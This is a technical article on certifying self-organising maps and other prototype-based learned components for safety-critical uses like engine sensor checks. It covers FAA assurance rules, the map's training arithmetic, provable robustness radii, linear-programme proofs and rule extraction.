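# Certifying self-organising maps and other learned clustering and neural components in safety-critical systems

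## Self-organising maps and what certification demands

A self-organising map is a neural network that sorts unlabelled data into groups. It stores a grid of examples, called prototypes, and assigns each new input to the prototype it most resembles. The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method around 1981–82. In *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013), he put the number of publications about it at more than 10,000.

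Most applications of self-organising maps can do little harm, such as arranging document collections, exploring genetic data or grouping customers. Engineers have also tried the maps in jet engine control and in the flight controls of a NASA F-15, where a wrong answer could kill someone. Such equipment needs certification, an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety rules. Those rules developed around software that people write line by line, whereas a trained map gets most of its behaviour from data.

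### The vocabulary of safety

A system is safety-critical if its failure could directly cause death, serious injury or major damage. The computer that meters fuel to a jet engine is an example. Suppose it has a function that judges whether a temperature sensor has failed and, if so, replaces the reading with an estimate. A hazard is a system state that could lead to an accident. Here the hazard might be a loss of thrust during take-off because the function rejected a healthy sensor and replaced its reading with a wrong estimate.

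The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets lower probability limits for more severe failures in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on airliner systems. A "major" failure condition, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's work, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a "hazardous" one, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which involves multiple deaths. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA counts several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent. This affects the fuel computer because both engines of a twin-jet usually run the same software, so a mistake in the sensor check could cut thrust on both sides at once.

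Unlike wear in a bearing, a programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs, so it is hard to assign it an hourly failure rate. For complex systems, the FAA therefore also looks for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. A component's assurance level sets how rigorous this work must be and depends on how severe the component's failure would be.

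Verification means checking that a component meets its stated requirements. For example, if a sensor's reading drifts five per cent from its twin's, the fuel computer may have to report the sensor as failed within half a second, and engineers can test whether it does. Validation means checking that the requirements suit the intended use. The five per cent limit may be too strict for an engine in heavy rain. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, similarly note that learned components can work as trained but not as intended.

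A safety case gathers all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. A top claim ("the sensor check is acceptably safe") branches into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Side boxes record the context and assumptions.

### Tracing code to requirements

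Conventional software assurance relies heavily on tracing. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own projects, requires managers of its higher classes of software to keep two-way links between requirements, hazards, design, code and tests. The links show that the project has implemented and tested every requirement and, when traced back from the code, that the program contains no function without a reason for it. NASA's software handbook gives this check for unexplained functions as part of the rationale for the rule.

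In structural coverage analysis, a related check, engineers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes an extremely rigorous form of this analysis for the top level of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

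A trained map can pass both checks even when the requirements don't explain its behaviour. The program that runs it is a short loop that computes the distance from the input to each prototype and keeps the smallest. An engineer can trace every line of that loop to a requirement, and a handful of test inputs will execute all of it. But the map's behaviour depends on the values in its prototypes. A map with 100 prototypes and eight sensor readings holds 800 of these values, and no requirement explains why any of them was chosen.

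Tambon and colleagues write that programmers used to write the rules down, but an algorithm now generates them from training data, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* traces the difficulty to the assumption in conventional methods that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. For a self-organising map, this assumption fails only in part. Nobody chose the 800 numbers, but anyone can read a prototype as a temperature, a pressure and a vibration level and ask whether an engine could ever be in that state.

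### How a map works, step by step

Each input is a vector x, a list of measurements taken together. The map holds prototypes w_1, w_2 and so on. Each prototype is a list of the same length as x and has a fixed place on a grid, which is usually flat. Training changes only the numbers in the prototypes. According to Kohonen, maps typically have from a few dozen to a few hundred prototypes, and one has to find the right size by trial and error because it can't be worked out beforehand.

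The engineer has to scale the measurements before training. Otherwise, an exhaust temperature in hundreds of degrees would outweigh a vibration reading in fractions of a millimetre, and the map would in effect sort by temperature alone. Kohonen's remedy is to give every measurement the same variance or range.

Training then repeats three steps.

1. Take one example x from the training data.
2. Find the best-matching unit b, the prototype closest to x. In symbols, b is the value of i that makes ‖x − w_i‖ smallest, where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance.
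3. Move every prototype some way towards x by the update rule:

w_i ← w_i + α(t)·h(b,i,t)·(x − w_i)

The arrow means "replace the left side by the right side", and t counts the training steps. The bracket (x − w_i) is the gap between the example and prototype i. The learning rate α(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share of the gap to close, and it shrinks as training goes on. The neighbourhood function h(b,i,t) equals 1 for the best-matching unit itself and falls towards 0 for prototypes further from it on the grid. A common choice is

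h(b,i,t) = exp(−d(b,i)² / 2σ(t)²)

where d(b,i) is the distance between the two places on the grid, regardless of how similar their contents are, and σ(t) is a radius that also shrinks. Kohonen advises starting the radius at about half the width of the grid and reducing it over roughly 1,000 steps. It should never reach zero, because the process then loses its power to keep the grid in order.

Three prototypes in a row, one grid step apart, are enough to show the arithmetic. The two measurements are temperature and vibration, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The new example is x = (0.60, 0.60), the learning rate is 0.5 and the radius is 1.

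| Prototype | Before | Distance to x | h | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.61 | (0.32, 0.25) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.22 | 1 | (0.55, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.90, 0.80) | 0.36 | 0.61 | (0.81, 0.74) |

Prototype 2 is closest to the example, so it is the best-matching unit. Its gap to the example is (0.10, 0.20), and closing half of that gap moves it to (0.55, 0.50). Its neighbours close about 30 per cent of their gaps, because 0.5 × 0.61 is roughly 0.30. Late in training, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a radius of 0.5, the same example would move prototype 2 only to (0.505, 0.41), and each neighbour by less than 0.005. The wide early updates move neighbouring prototypes together, which is why neighbours on a finished map usually respond to similar inputs. The narrow late updates then fit each prototype mainly to the inputs nearest it.

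This stepwise rule is the standard way to explain the method, but Kohonen recommends a batch version for practical work. The batch version assigns all the training examples to their best-matching units, then replaces every prototype at once with the average of the examples that fell in its neighbourhood, and repeats this from a few to a few dozen times. It has no learning rate to choose, and Kohonen says it converges faster and more safely. Whether either version produces a good map is a separate problem.

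A trained map groups examples but doesn't name the groups. To use it to classify faults, an engineer labels each prototype, commonly with the majority class among the examples that match it. This step deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the label doesn't record how large the majority was. For example, a prototype that matched 51 healthy engines and 49 damaged ones is labelled "healthy".

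In use, the map compares a new reading with all the prototypes and returns the label of the nearest. The set of inputs nearest to one prototype is its Voronoi cell, and since the cells cover every possible input, the map always returns an answer. For example, a reading of (0.10, 0.90) means a cool engine that is shaking violently. It resembles none of the three updated prototypes above, but the map still returns the label of the best-matching unit, number 2, which is 0.60 away. Only the distance reveals the mismatch, and several of the methods described below depend on it.

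### Relatives of the map

A self-organising map becomes k-means when only the best-matching unit moves. K-means has no grid, and Cottrell, Hammer and colleagues point out in *Batch and median neural gas* that its result depends strongly on where the prototypes start.

Neural gas also drops the fixed grid, but each example still moves several prototypes. The method ranks prototypes by their distance from the example and moves the closest one most and each subsequent one less.

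Learning vector quantisation needs labelled data and gives each prototype a class from the start. As *Discriminative Probabilistic Prototype Learning* (2012) summarises it, prototypes move towards examples of their own class and away from examples of other classes. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, treats the method as a forerunner of current methods that store prototypes inside deep networks. Those prototypes are often in a space that the network has learned, so an engineer can no longer read them as temperatures and pressures.

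Dynamic cell structures add prototypes during training and build their own links between them. *Dynamic Cell Structures* (Bruske and Sommer, 1994) combined Kohonen's way of moving prototypes with a rule that adjusts the links to follow the shape of the data. Growing neural gas is almost the same algorithm, according to *A Growing Self-Organizing Network for Reconstructing Curves and Surfaces* (2008). NASA used a dynamic cell structure on the F-15.

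### Training, use and learning in service

Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion (2025), in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps*, separate two modes of operation. Training builds the map from data, and mapping assigns new data to the finished map. If the prototypes never change once the map is in service, it is a frozen map, and engineers can examine the very numbers that will fly. If they go on changing, the map is doing online learning. (Writers on clustering also say "online" for the stepwise rule, which updates after each example, even when all the training happens in a laboratory. Here the term always means learning in service.)

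The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and it wants separate assurance methods for the two. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that designers can do the assurance work for a learned system during design and validation. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes it as saying that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile".

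Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, describe the F-15 programme's two neural networks. A fixed network, trained beforehand, supplied baseline estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. The other, a dynamic cell structure, learned in flight to account for changes such as a failed actuator. The paper is concerned with the adaptive network because traditional assurance methods make no allowance for software that changes after delivery.

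### The jobs these methods do

The most obvious use of self-organising maps is sorting faults. A map groups vibration or pressure records, experts label the groups with fault names, and each new record gets the label of the group it matches. Maps are also used to inspect structures. *An optimal baseline selection methodology for data-driven damage detection and temperature compensation* (2025) uses one in a method that looks for damage with ultrasonic waves.

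Flagging abnormal data does not require fault names. Xu and Saleh (2020), in *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications*, distinguish it from clustering because the aim is to find observations that do not fit, and they list self-organising maps among the common tools for it. *Federated Learning for Efficient Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the usual method to industrial sensor data. It trains a map of 50 by 50 prototypes on the first 60 per cent of each dataset, assumed to represent normal operation, and then measures abnormality as the distance from each reading to its best-matching unit. That assumption is the weak point, because if a machine was already faulty during that period, the map would store the fault as normal.

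Other neural networks can also detect faults. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, trained a network to reproduce sensor data from healthy turbofan engines in a NASA benchmark, and raised an alert when the reproduction error stayed high. This error serves the same purpose as distance in a self-organising map. They report few false alarms and high recall, meaning the method caught most of the faults. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) applies unsupervised detection to measurements from a nuclear research reactor.

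Approximating a function is the least familiar of these uses. Each prototype has an output value as well as a position, so the network can turn an input into a number. One of the networks on the F-15 took speed, altitude and two airflow angles as inputs, and its outputs were quantities that describe how the aircraft pitches. Errors in this use vary in size, and a small error everywhere may do less harm than an output that jumps between neighbouring cells.

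How much this matters for safety depends on whether the output goes to a person or a controller. In an advisory role, the component informs a person who decides what to do. Sánchez and colleagues propose theirs as an early-warning layer alongside models that predict an engine's remaining life, so a false alarm would typically lead to an inspection. In an acting role, the output goes straight into a controller. If the same alarm were connected to the fuel valve, a false one could shut down a healthy engine on take-off, so the component would need a higher assurance level. The FAA's roadmap notes that responsibility moves from the operator to the system designer when automation takes over a task from people.

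The two roles are harder to separate in practice than on a block diagram. An advisory tool protects people only if its user has the time and independent information to disagree with it. A mechanic with a day to inspect an engine using a borescope (a camera for looking inside it) has both, but a pilot with three seconds and one flashing light has neither, so for safety purposes the light comes close to acting on its own. Missed faults also matter if an airline lengthens its inspection intervals because the monitor has raised no alarms, since the airline is then relying on the monitor to decide when to inspect.

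## What can be proved about a trained map

The prototypes in a frozen map are learned, but the rule for finding the nearest one is simple geometry, so an engineer can use it to prove facts about every possible input, including untested ones. The proofs hold only while the prototypes stay fixed. If the map keeps learning in service, each update moves some of the borders, and the engineer has to redo the proofs.

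### Cells with flat sides

Take two prototypes, w_i and w_j. An input x is at least as close to w_i as to w_j when

‖x − w_i‖² ≤ ‖x − w_j‖²

Squaring changes nothing here, because the larger of two distances also has the larger square. Multiplying out both sides gives

‖x‖² − 2w_i·x + ‖w_i‖² ≤ ‖x‖² − 2w_j·x + ‖w_j‖²

where the dot is an instruction to multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. The term ‖x‖² stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves

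2(w_j − w_i)·x ≤ ‖w_j‖² − ‖w_i‖²

The entries of x are the only unknowns in this inequality, and each appears only multiplied by a constant, so the inequality is linear and its border is flat. With two readings, the border is the straight line midway between the prototypes, at right angles to the line joining them. With three readings it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

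The Voronoi cell of w_i contains the inputs that satisfy this inequality against every other prototype. In a map of 100 prototypes, there are 99 such inequalities, and each restricts the cell to one side of a flat boundary. The cell is therefore convex, which means that if two inputs lie in it, so does every input on the straight line between them. If tests show that two engine states share a best-matching unit, every state on the line between them must have that unit too, whereas two tests of a deep neural network prove nothing about the inputs in between.

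The outputs are even easier to check. If each prototype stores one output, a map of 100 prototypes can produce at most 100 different outputs, and a reviewer can read them all in a few minutes. If the stored fuel corrections run from −3 to +4 per cent, no input can make the map output a 5 per cent correction. Some maps blend the outputs of several prototypes, so the list of possible outputs is no longer finite. But if the blending weights are never negative and add up to one, the result still stays between −3 and +4 per cent.

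Describing the cells in full is much harder than writing down their inequalities. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that computing a complete Voronoi diagram for n points with d readings each takes roughly n log n + n^(d/2) steps, with d/2 rounded up. For 100 prototypes, the second term is 100 million with eight readings and 10^20 with 20. The full description would not help a human reader much either. Darrah and colleagues, who turned the cells of the F-15 network into if-then rules, expected that an exact description could be no easier to understand than the raw weights. The checks below need only the inequalities.

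### How far an input can move

Sensors drift and pick up noise, so it helps to know how large an error has to be before it changes the best-matching unit. The distance from a point to a flat border follows from a standard formula: take the difference between the two sides of the border's equation at that point, and divide by the length of the list that multiplies x. Here the difference is ‖w_j‖² − ‖w_i‖² − 2(w_j − w_i)·x. Putting the cancelled term back turns this into ‖x − w_j‖² − ‖x − w_i‖². The list that multiplies x is 2(w_j − w_i), so

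distance to border = (‖x − w_j‖² − ‖x − w_i‖²) / (2‖w_j − w_i‖)

A small example uses three prototypes with two readings each: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3). The input is (1, 1).

| Prototype | Squared distance to input | Distance to input | Distance from input to its border with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | – |
| B (4, 0) | 10 | 3.16 | (10 − 2) / (2 × 4) = 1 |
| C (0, 3) | 5 | 2.24 | (5 − 2) / (2 × 3) = 0.5 |

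A sketch confirms the result. The border between A and B is the vertical line where the first reading equals 2, and that between A and C is the horizontal line where the second reading equals 1.5. A is the best-matching unit, and no disturbance smaller than 0.5 can change that. This 0.5 is usually called the robustness radius of the input.

A quicker estimate uses only the two distances. If an input moves by r, the triangle inequality means its distance to any prototype changes by at most r. At worst, the distance to A grows by r and the distance to C shrinks by r, so A stays closer as long as r is less than half the gap between the two distances. In the example, that is (2.24 − 1.41) / 2, or about 0.41. This half-gap bound is safe but pessimistic, because a single movement seldom increases one distance and decreases the other by the full r.

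The half-gap bound can never exceed the exact distance. Writing d_i and d_j for the distances from x to the two prototypes, the exact formula equals

(d_j − d_i)/2 × (d_j + d_i)/‖w_j − w_i‖

The first factor is the half-gap bound. The second is at least 1, because the distance from one prototype to the other through x can't be shorter than the direct distance. The two results agree when x lies on the straight line between the prototypes, and they differ more as x moves away from that line.

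Engineers usually care more about the label than about the best-matching unit. Suppose A and C are both labelled "healthy" and B is labelled "damaged". Crossing from A's cell into C's then leaves the label unchanged, and the input has to move 1.0, to the border with B, before the label changes. In general the calculation is harder, because cells with the same label can form a non-convex region, and the nearest point with another label may lie at a corner where borders meet. For each prototype with a different label, Wang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to find the shortest distance the input must move to be closer to that prototype than to every prototype with the original label. The smallest of these distances is the exact radius.

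The radius measures total straight-line movement, but a sensor's data sheet gives a tolerance for that sensor alone. If eight readings can all be wrong by e at once, the total movement can reach e × √8, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to an error of about 0.18 in each. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses a better formula for this case, which replaces the length of w_j − w_i in the denominator with the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With this formula, the two readings in the example can each be wrong by almost 0.5 at once, whereas dividing the radius by √2 would allow only 0.35.

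### Ruling out an output across a whole region

A robustness radius covers only the inputs close to one given input, while a safety requirement usually covers a range. For example, the sensor check in the fuel computer described earlier might be required never to report the temperature sensor as failed while all eight readings are within their normal take-off limits. Testing can't prove that the check meets this requirement, because even ten levels of each reading make 100 million combinations, and a thin slice of a forbidden cell could still lie between the test points.

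A linear programme can settle whether any input in the region produces the forbidden output, "sensor failed". In a linear programme, a solver either finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities or establishes that none exist. The engineer sets up one programme for each prototype labelled "sensor failed", using the inequalities of that prototype's cell and the upper and lower limits on each reading. If no programme has a solution, no input in the region can produce the forbidden output. If one does, the solver returns an input that produces it, which the engineer can examine to decide whether the map or the requirement is at fault.

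In the example with A, B and C, suppose the first reading ranges from 0 to 3, the second ranges from 0 to 1.2, and C's output is forbidden. An input in C's cell must be at least as close to C as to A, which requires a second reading of at least 1.5. The second reading is at most 1.2, so C's output can't occur anywhere in the region. If B's output were forbidden instead, the solver would find a counterexample such as (2.5, 0).

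For a 10-by-10 map with eight readings, each programme has eight unknowns, 99 inequalities for the rival prototypes and 16 for the limits on the readings. If 12 prototypes carry the forbidden label, the proof takes 12 programmes, and checking every label on the map would take 100. These problems are tiny compared with those in research on image classifiers, where Wang and colleagues started from about 54,000 optimisation problems per image, each with hundreds of unknowns. They also point out that finding the smallest harmful disturbance is NP-hard for a neural network built from the common on-off units called ReLUs. In the worst case, the running time of every known method therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network.

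The region can be a box or any other shape defined by linear conditions, since the programme accepts any linear condition. For example, the condition that the two temperature sensors agree to within five per cent excludes combinations of readings that the requirement doesn't cover. The programme can't include conditions on time, because the map processes one input at a time. A requirement to report a fault within half a second therefore needs a separate analysis of the software around the map.

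The engineer doesn't have to trust the solver either. When a linear programme has no solution, some set of multipliers always combines its inequalities into a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1, and a short program can check those multipliers in exact arithmetic. In the example with C, the contradiction is that the same quantity must be at least 1.5 and at most 1.2. A certification authority can therefore examine a few lines of checking code instead of a large commercial solver.

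### Experiments on robustness

Machine-learning researchers use the word "certified" in a sense that doesn't involve an aviation authority. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of neural networks designed for provable robustness, calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return, for a given input, a non-zero radius within which the answer can't change. A map easily meets this definition, as does a linear classifier, which has only flat borders.

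Proofs are attractive in this field partly because testing has a poor record. Researchers test a classifier by attacking it, which means searching for the small change to an input that does the most harm. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that when Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks against 49 published defences, all but one were less robust than first reported. A bound on the worst case also covers ordinary noise and drift of the same size, so it is useful even for a temperature sensor that nobody is attacking.

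The half-gap bound became a practical tool in 2020, when Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved it for a wide family of distance measures in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. They tested it mainly with generalised learning vector quantisation, a form of the labelled-prototype method described earlier. Its training formula favours placing a prototype of the correct class much closer to each input than any prototype of another class, which widens the gap that the bound depends on. One of their data sets was MNIST, which contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, so each prototype is also a small image.

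With 256 prototypes for each digit, the classifier got 4.2 per cent of the test images wrong. The bound could prove, for only 34.4 per cent of them, that the answer would stay correct within a radius of 1.58, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 6 per cent of its range. The bound's advantage is speed, since it takes one more arithmetic operation once the classifier has found its distances. Saralajew and colleagues certified a whole test set in the 15 seconds that a competing method, based on random sampling, took to certify one colour photograph.

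Much of the apparent weakness came from the bound. Voráček and Hein computed the exact radii for the same trained classifier and found that 67.1 per cent of the images were safe at 1.58. They then trained their own prototypes to maximise the sharper border distance and compared these with neural networks with firm guarantees. Their figures for MNIST are below.

| Classifier | Correct, undisturbed (%) | Proved correct within 1.58 (%) |
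|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of 2020, half-gap bound | 95.8 | 34.4 |
| Same prototypes, exact radius | 95.8 | 67.1 |
| Prototypes trained on border distance, exact radius | 97.3 | 73.0 |
| Every training image as a prototype, exact radius | 96.9 | 47.3 |
| Best neural network with a firm guarantee | 97.0 | 62.8 |

The exact calculation took about half a second per image with 4,000 prototypes. The border formula alone was much faster, taking 33 seconds for all 10,000 test images. Its average radius was 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99 and well above the half-gap bound's 0.39. Part of the gain came from counting only disturbances that keep brightness between 0 and 1, since values outside that range are impossible. The same restriction applies to a pressure sensor with a fixed output range.

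All this depends on the classifier using straight-line distance. Voráček and Hein show that computing the exact radius is NP-hard if the classifier instead compares inputs by their largest single difference. It is also NP-hard if the classifier adds up the absolute differences, unless the disturbance limit applies to each reading separately. A designer who changes the distance formula to save a few multiplications could therefore lose the best available proof method.

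The first exact results were for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which keep every training example as a prototype. Wang and colleagues showed that moving an input straight towards an example of another class, which earlier work had assumed was the quickest way to change the answer, can overestimate the radius (the smallest movement that changes the answer) by any factor. On 100 correctly classified MNIST digits, their exact method found an average radius of 1.49, while the best of the earlier attacks they compared needed movements of 1.62 on average. They sorted the examples of other classes by distance and discarded those that could not give a smaller radius, which left between two and three optimisation problems per image instead of 54,000.

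Wang and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a small convolutional neural network, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. The network was better on clean images, with 1.1 per cent errors against 3.4. Under attack its errors rose to 82 per cent, and the verification method they used couldn't prove any image safe. The nearest-neighbour classifier's exact worst-case error was 27 per cent. On pictures of clothing the gap almost closed, at 78 per cent against 82. They don't claim that nearest neighbours are better in general, and they expect poor accuracy on more complex images.

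Engine readings have far fewer dimensions than images, so these percentages don't carry over to them, but the dependence on training probably does. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a related method that weighs the votes of all its prototypes and trains them by a different formula. It misclassified 1.7 per cent of clean digits, against 3.7 per cent for their main classifier. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, an attack made it misclassify every image, while the main classifier's error rate stayed below 21 per cent. A self-organising map trains without labels, so nothing in its training widens the gap between classes. The geometry will still give correct radii for it, but they may be small.

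Prototypes are estimated from a limited sample, and two papers address the resulting error. *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* (2026) assigns shapes and networks to the class with the nearest average. It checks once, at the end of training, whether the likely sampling error in those averages is less than half the gap between classes. If it is, every prediction matches the one that perfectly known averages would give. If not, the classifier makes no predictions. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) makes a similar check for each input and also allows for disturbances to that input. Neither theorem applies directly to a self-organising map, because its prototypes aren't class averages, but developers still have reason to ask how far another year of flight data would have moved the map's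 borders.

The proofs apply in the space that contains the prototypes. If a deep network processes the sensor readings first, a tiny change in a reading can become a large change in that space. Khan and colleagues explain that the radius then guarantees nothing about the sensor readings unless someone can bound how much the network stretches distances.

### Outer cells run to infinity

The cells cover all of space, so some of them extend to infinity. A cell does this when its prototype lies on the outside of the cloud of prototypes, as A, B and C do. With eight readings, a prototype can be on the outside in many more directions, so most of the 100 prototypes can have unbounded cells.

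The robustness radius does not reveal this. The input (1000, 0) is implausibly far from all three prototypes. The nearest is B, 996 away, and the nearest border, between B and C, is about 799 away. The exact formula therefore gives this input a radius about 1,600 times that of the sensible input (1, 1). The half-gap bound is better because it can never exceed half the distance between two prototypes. Here it is 2, but that is still larger than the bound for the sensible input. A monitor therefore has to reject such inputs by their distance to the best-matching unit.

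Linear programmes avoid the difficulty as long as the region has limits, but the proof covers only inputs inside those limits. Some other part of the system has to enforce the limits, and the safety argument has to include that part.

A prototype can also hold impossible values. Darrah and colleagues give an example from the F-15 network, where neither speed nor altitude is ever zero within the accepted range. A programmer might naturally start the first two prototypes with all their values at zero, but this can distort the cells so that the network admits values outside the flight envelope. An engineer can catch this in a frozen map by comparing each stored number with the physical limits of its sensor.

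### Jumps, ties and rounding

A map with one output per cell is a step function, so its output is constant within each cell and jumps at the border. If cell A stores a fuel correction of 1 per cent and cell C stores 4 per cent, a vibration reading that flickers between 1.49 and 1.51 makes the correction switch back and forth between them. This might not matter to a pilot reading a display, but a control loop could turn the flicker into a real oscillation. Darrah and colleagues suggest that a flight-control network may be required to change smoothly between regions of the flight envelope, which a plain step function can't do.

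An engineer can calculate a limit on the jumps. Two cells are neighbours if some input is equally close to both prototypes and no closer to any other, and a linear programme can also check this. A map of 100 prototypes has 4,950 pairs to check. The largest difference between the stored outputs of neighbouring cells is the largest jump that can occur when a reading drifts across a single border.

Any map with more than one label has inputs next to a border, where the radius is almost zero, so it makes no sense to require a minimum radius everywhere. One option is to prove that no border between labels enters the region that matters most. Another is to compute the radius in service and withhold the answer when it is too small. Saralajew and colleagues tried this on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. Withholding every answer with a smaller radius catches every disturbed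 image that has switched label, but in their test it also rejected about 20 per cent of the ordinary images. A sensor check that gave no answer a fifth of the time would need a good fallback.

An input exactly on a border is equally close to two prototypes, so distance alone doesn't determine which one it belongs to. Saralajew and colleagues exclude such ties by assumption. Software has to select one, commonly the first in the list, and two processors that add the same numbers in a different order may round differently and select different prototypes. The fuel computers on the two engines could then classify identical readings differently. A written rule for ties removes only part of the problem, because the rounding differences remain.

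If rounding leaves every computed squared distance within e of its true value, the computer picks the right prototype whenever the true gap between the squares is more than 2e. For the input (1, 1), the squared distances to the two nearest prototypes are 2 and 5, a gap of 3, so the choice is correct if e is below 1.5. Rounding is more likely to cause errors with unscaled readings. The square of 900 degrees is 810,000, and single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so a program that works with such squares directly can lose a narrow gap. To allow for rounding in the linear programmes, the engineer adds 2e to the right-hand side of every inequality between prototypes, which makes each forbidden cell slightly larger. If there is still no solution, the proof covers ties and rounding too.

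The half-gap bound can also be used to check changes to the prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues define it as the distance that all the prototypes could move, in any directions, without changing the label of a given input. An engineer who stores the prototypes with fewer digits to save memory can therefore calculate how far each one shifts and compare that with the bound. If the input may be disturbed as well, the sum of the two movements has to stay below the bound.

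### The effect of units

The distances, and therefore the cells, depend on how the engineer scales the readings. The input (2.5, 2) has squared distances of 6.25 to B and 7.25 to C, so B is the best-matching unit. If the engineer records the second reading in units half the size, all its values double, which moves C to (0, 6) and the input to (2.5, 4). The squared distances are now 18.25 to B and 10.25 to C, so C becomes the best-matching unit even though the engine hasn't changed.

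The scaling is therefore part of the design, and engineers have to freeze and check it along with the prototypes. It also determines what a radius means physically. If one unit stands for 200 degrees of temperature or a tenth of a millimetre of vibration, a radius of 0.5 allows an error of 100 degrees or a twentieth of a millimetre. A healthy temperature sensor should drift far less than 100 degrees, but a twentieth of a millimetre of vibration might be ordinary noise. Engineers need to convert the radius into the units of each sensor, because a single number doesn't show this difference.

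Some methods learn the scaling during training. If all the prototypes share one learned scale, the borders stay flat, but the guarantee applies to disturbances measured on that scale. Saralajew and colleagues warn that such a classifier can be robust by its own measure and still look fragile by the ordinary one. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) covers the harder case in which each prototype has its own scale. Its guaranteed radius is the gap between two distances divided by the sum of their greatest stretches. With no stretching, the sum is 2, which gives the half-gap bound again. Strong stretching in even one direction shrinks the guaranteed radius in every direction. With separate scales the borders also curve, so the linear programmes above no longer apply.

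### A stable answer can be wrong

The true state of the engine does not appear in any of the inequalities, so they cannot show that a label is correct. *COMPLEX* (2026), which proves a radius for a nearest-neighbour classifier of geometric data, states explicitly that the input receives its neighbour's label whether that label is right or wrong. The published percentages for digits can count correct answers only because people had already labelled the test images. In flight, the computer can calculate the radius of a reading but has no correct label to check its answer against.

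A label can be robust to noise and still be unreliable. The prototype from the earlier section matched 51 healthy engines and 49 damaged ones, so it is labelled "healthy". A reading that coincides with this prototype sits well inside its cell. The reading's radius may be among the largest on the map, and moderate noise won't change its label. Going by the training data, though, that label is wrong almost half the time.

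## Turning a map into readable rules

If a map is in a form an engine specialist can read, the specialist can often judge whether a label is right, which can't be determined from geometry. Rule extraction translates a trained network into if-then statements, which a reviewer can compare with the written requirements. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks* that it should count as a formal method, a technique for checking software with logic and mathematics.

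### One box per cell

In 2004 Darrah and colleagues published a three-step algorithm for extracting rules from dynamic cell structures, which are related to self-organising maps but grow as they learn.

1. Group the training examples by best-matching unit, so that each cell has its own set.
2. In each set, find the lowest and highest value of every input variable.
3. Write one rule per cell. If every variable lies between its lowest and highest value, the output is the cell's category. If the network estimates numbers instead, the rule gives a range for each output.

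Each rule describes a box with sides parallel to the axes, the smallest such box that holds all the cell's training examples.

Darrah and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a standard test set of 150 iris flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. One of the rules, which a botanist could check against a handbook, labels a flower *virginica* if its sepals are 5.6 to 7.9 centimetres long and 2.2 to 3.8 wide, and its petals are 4.8 to 6.9 long and 1.4 to 2.5 wide.

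Darrah and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the flowers at random into five groups of 30, trained the network and extracted rules on four groups, and compared the rules with the network on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test. The rules and the network chose the same species for 123 of the 150 flowers (82 per cent). They don't say how they counted flowers that fell outside every box, or how often the rules or the network identified the species correctly.

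The second test used data from an F-15 simulator, with seven input and 26 output variables. Five networks shared the outputs, one for each aerodynamic coefficient. Assuming the units are feet and degrees, one rule from the pitching network applies between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, at 20,271 to 21,234 feet, with the nose 2.15 to 2.46 degrees above the oncoming air and almost no sideslip. In those conditions, the number that describes how strongly a change in nose angle pitches the aircraft lies between 0.346 and 0.409.

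The rule also gives ranges for three other outputs. Two of these are exactly zero, both here and in the other two printed rules. There may be a harmless reason. A reviewer could easily overlook the zeros in a table of weights but would probably ask about them in a rule.

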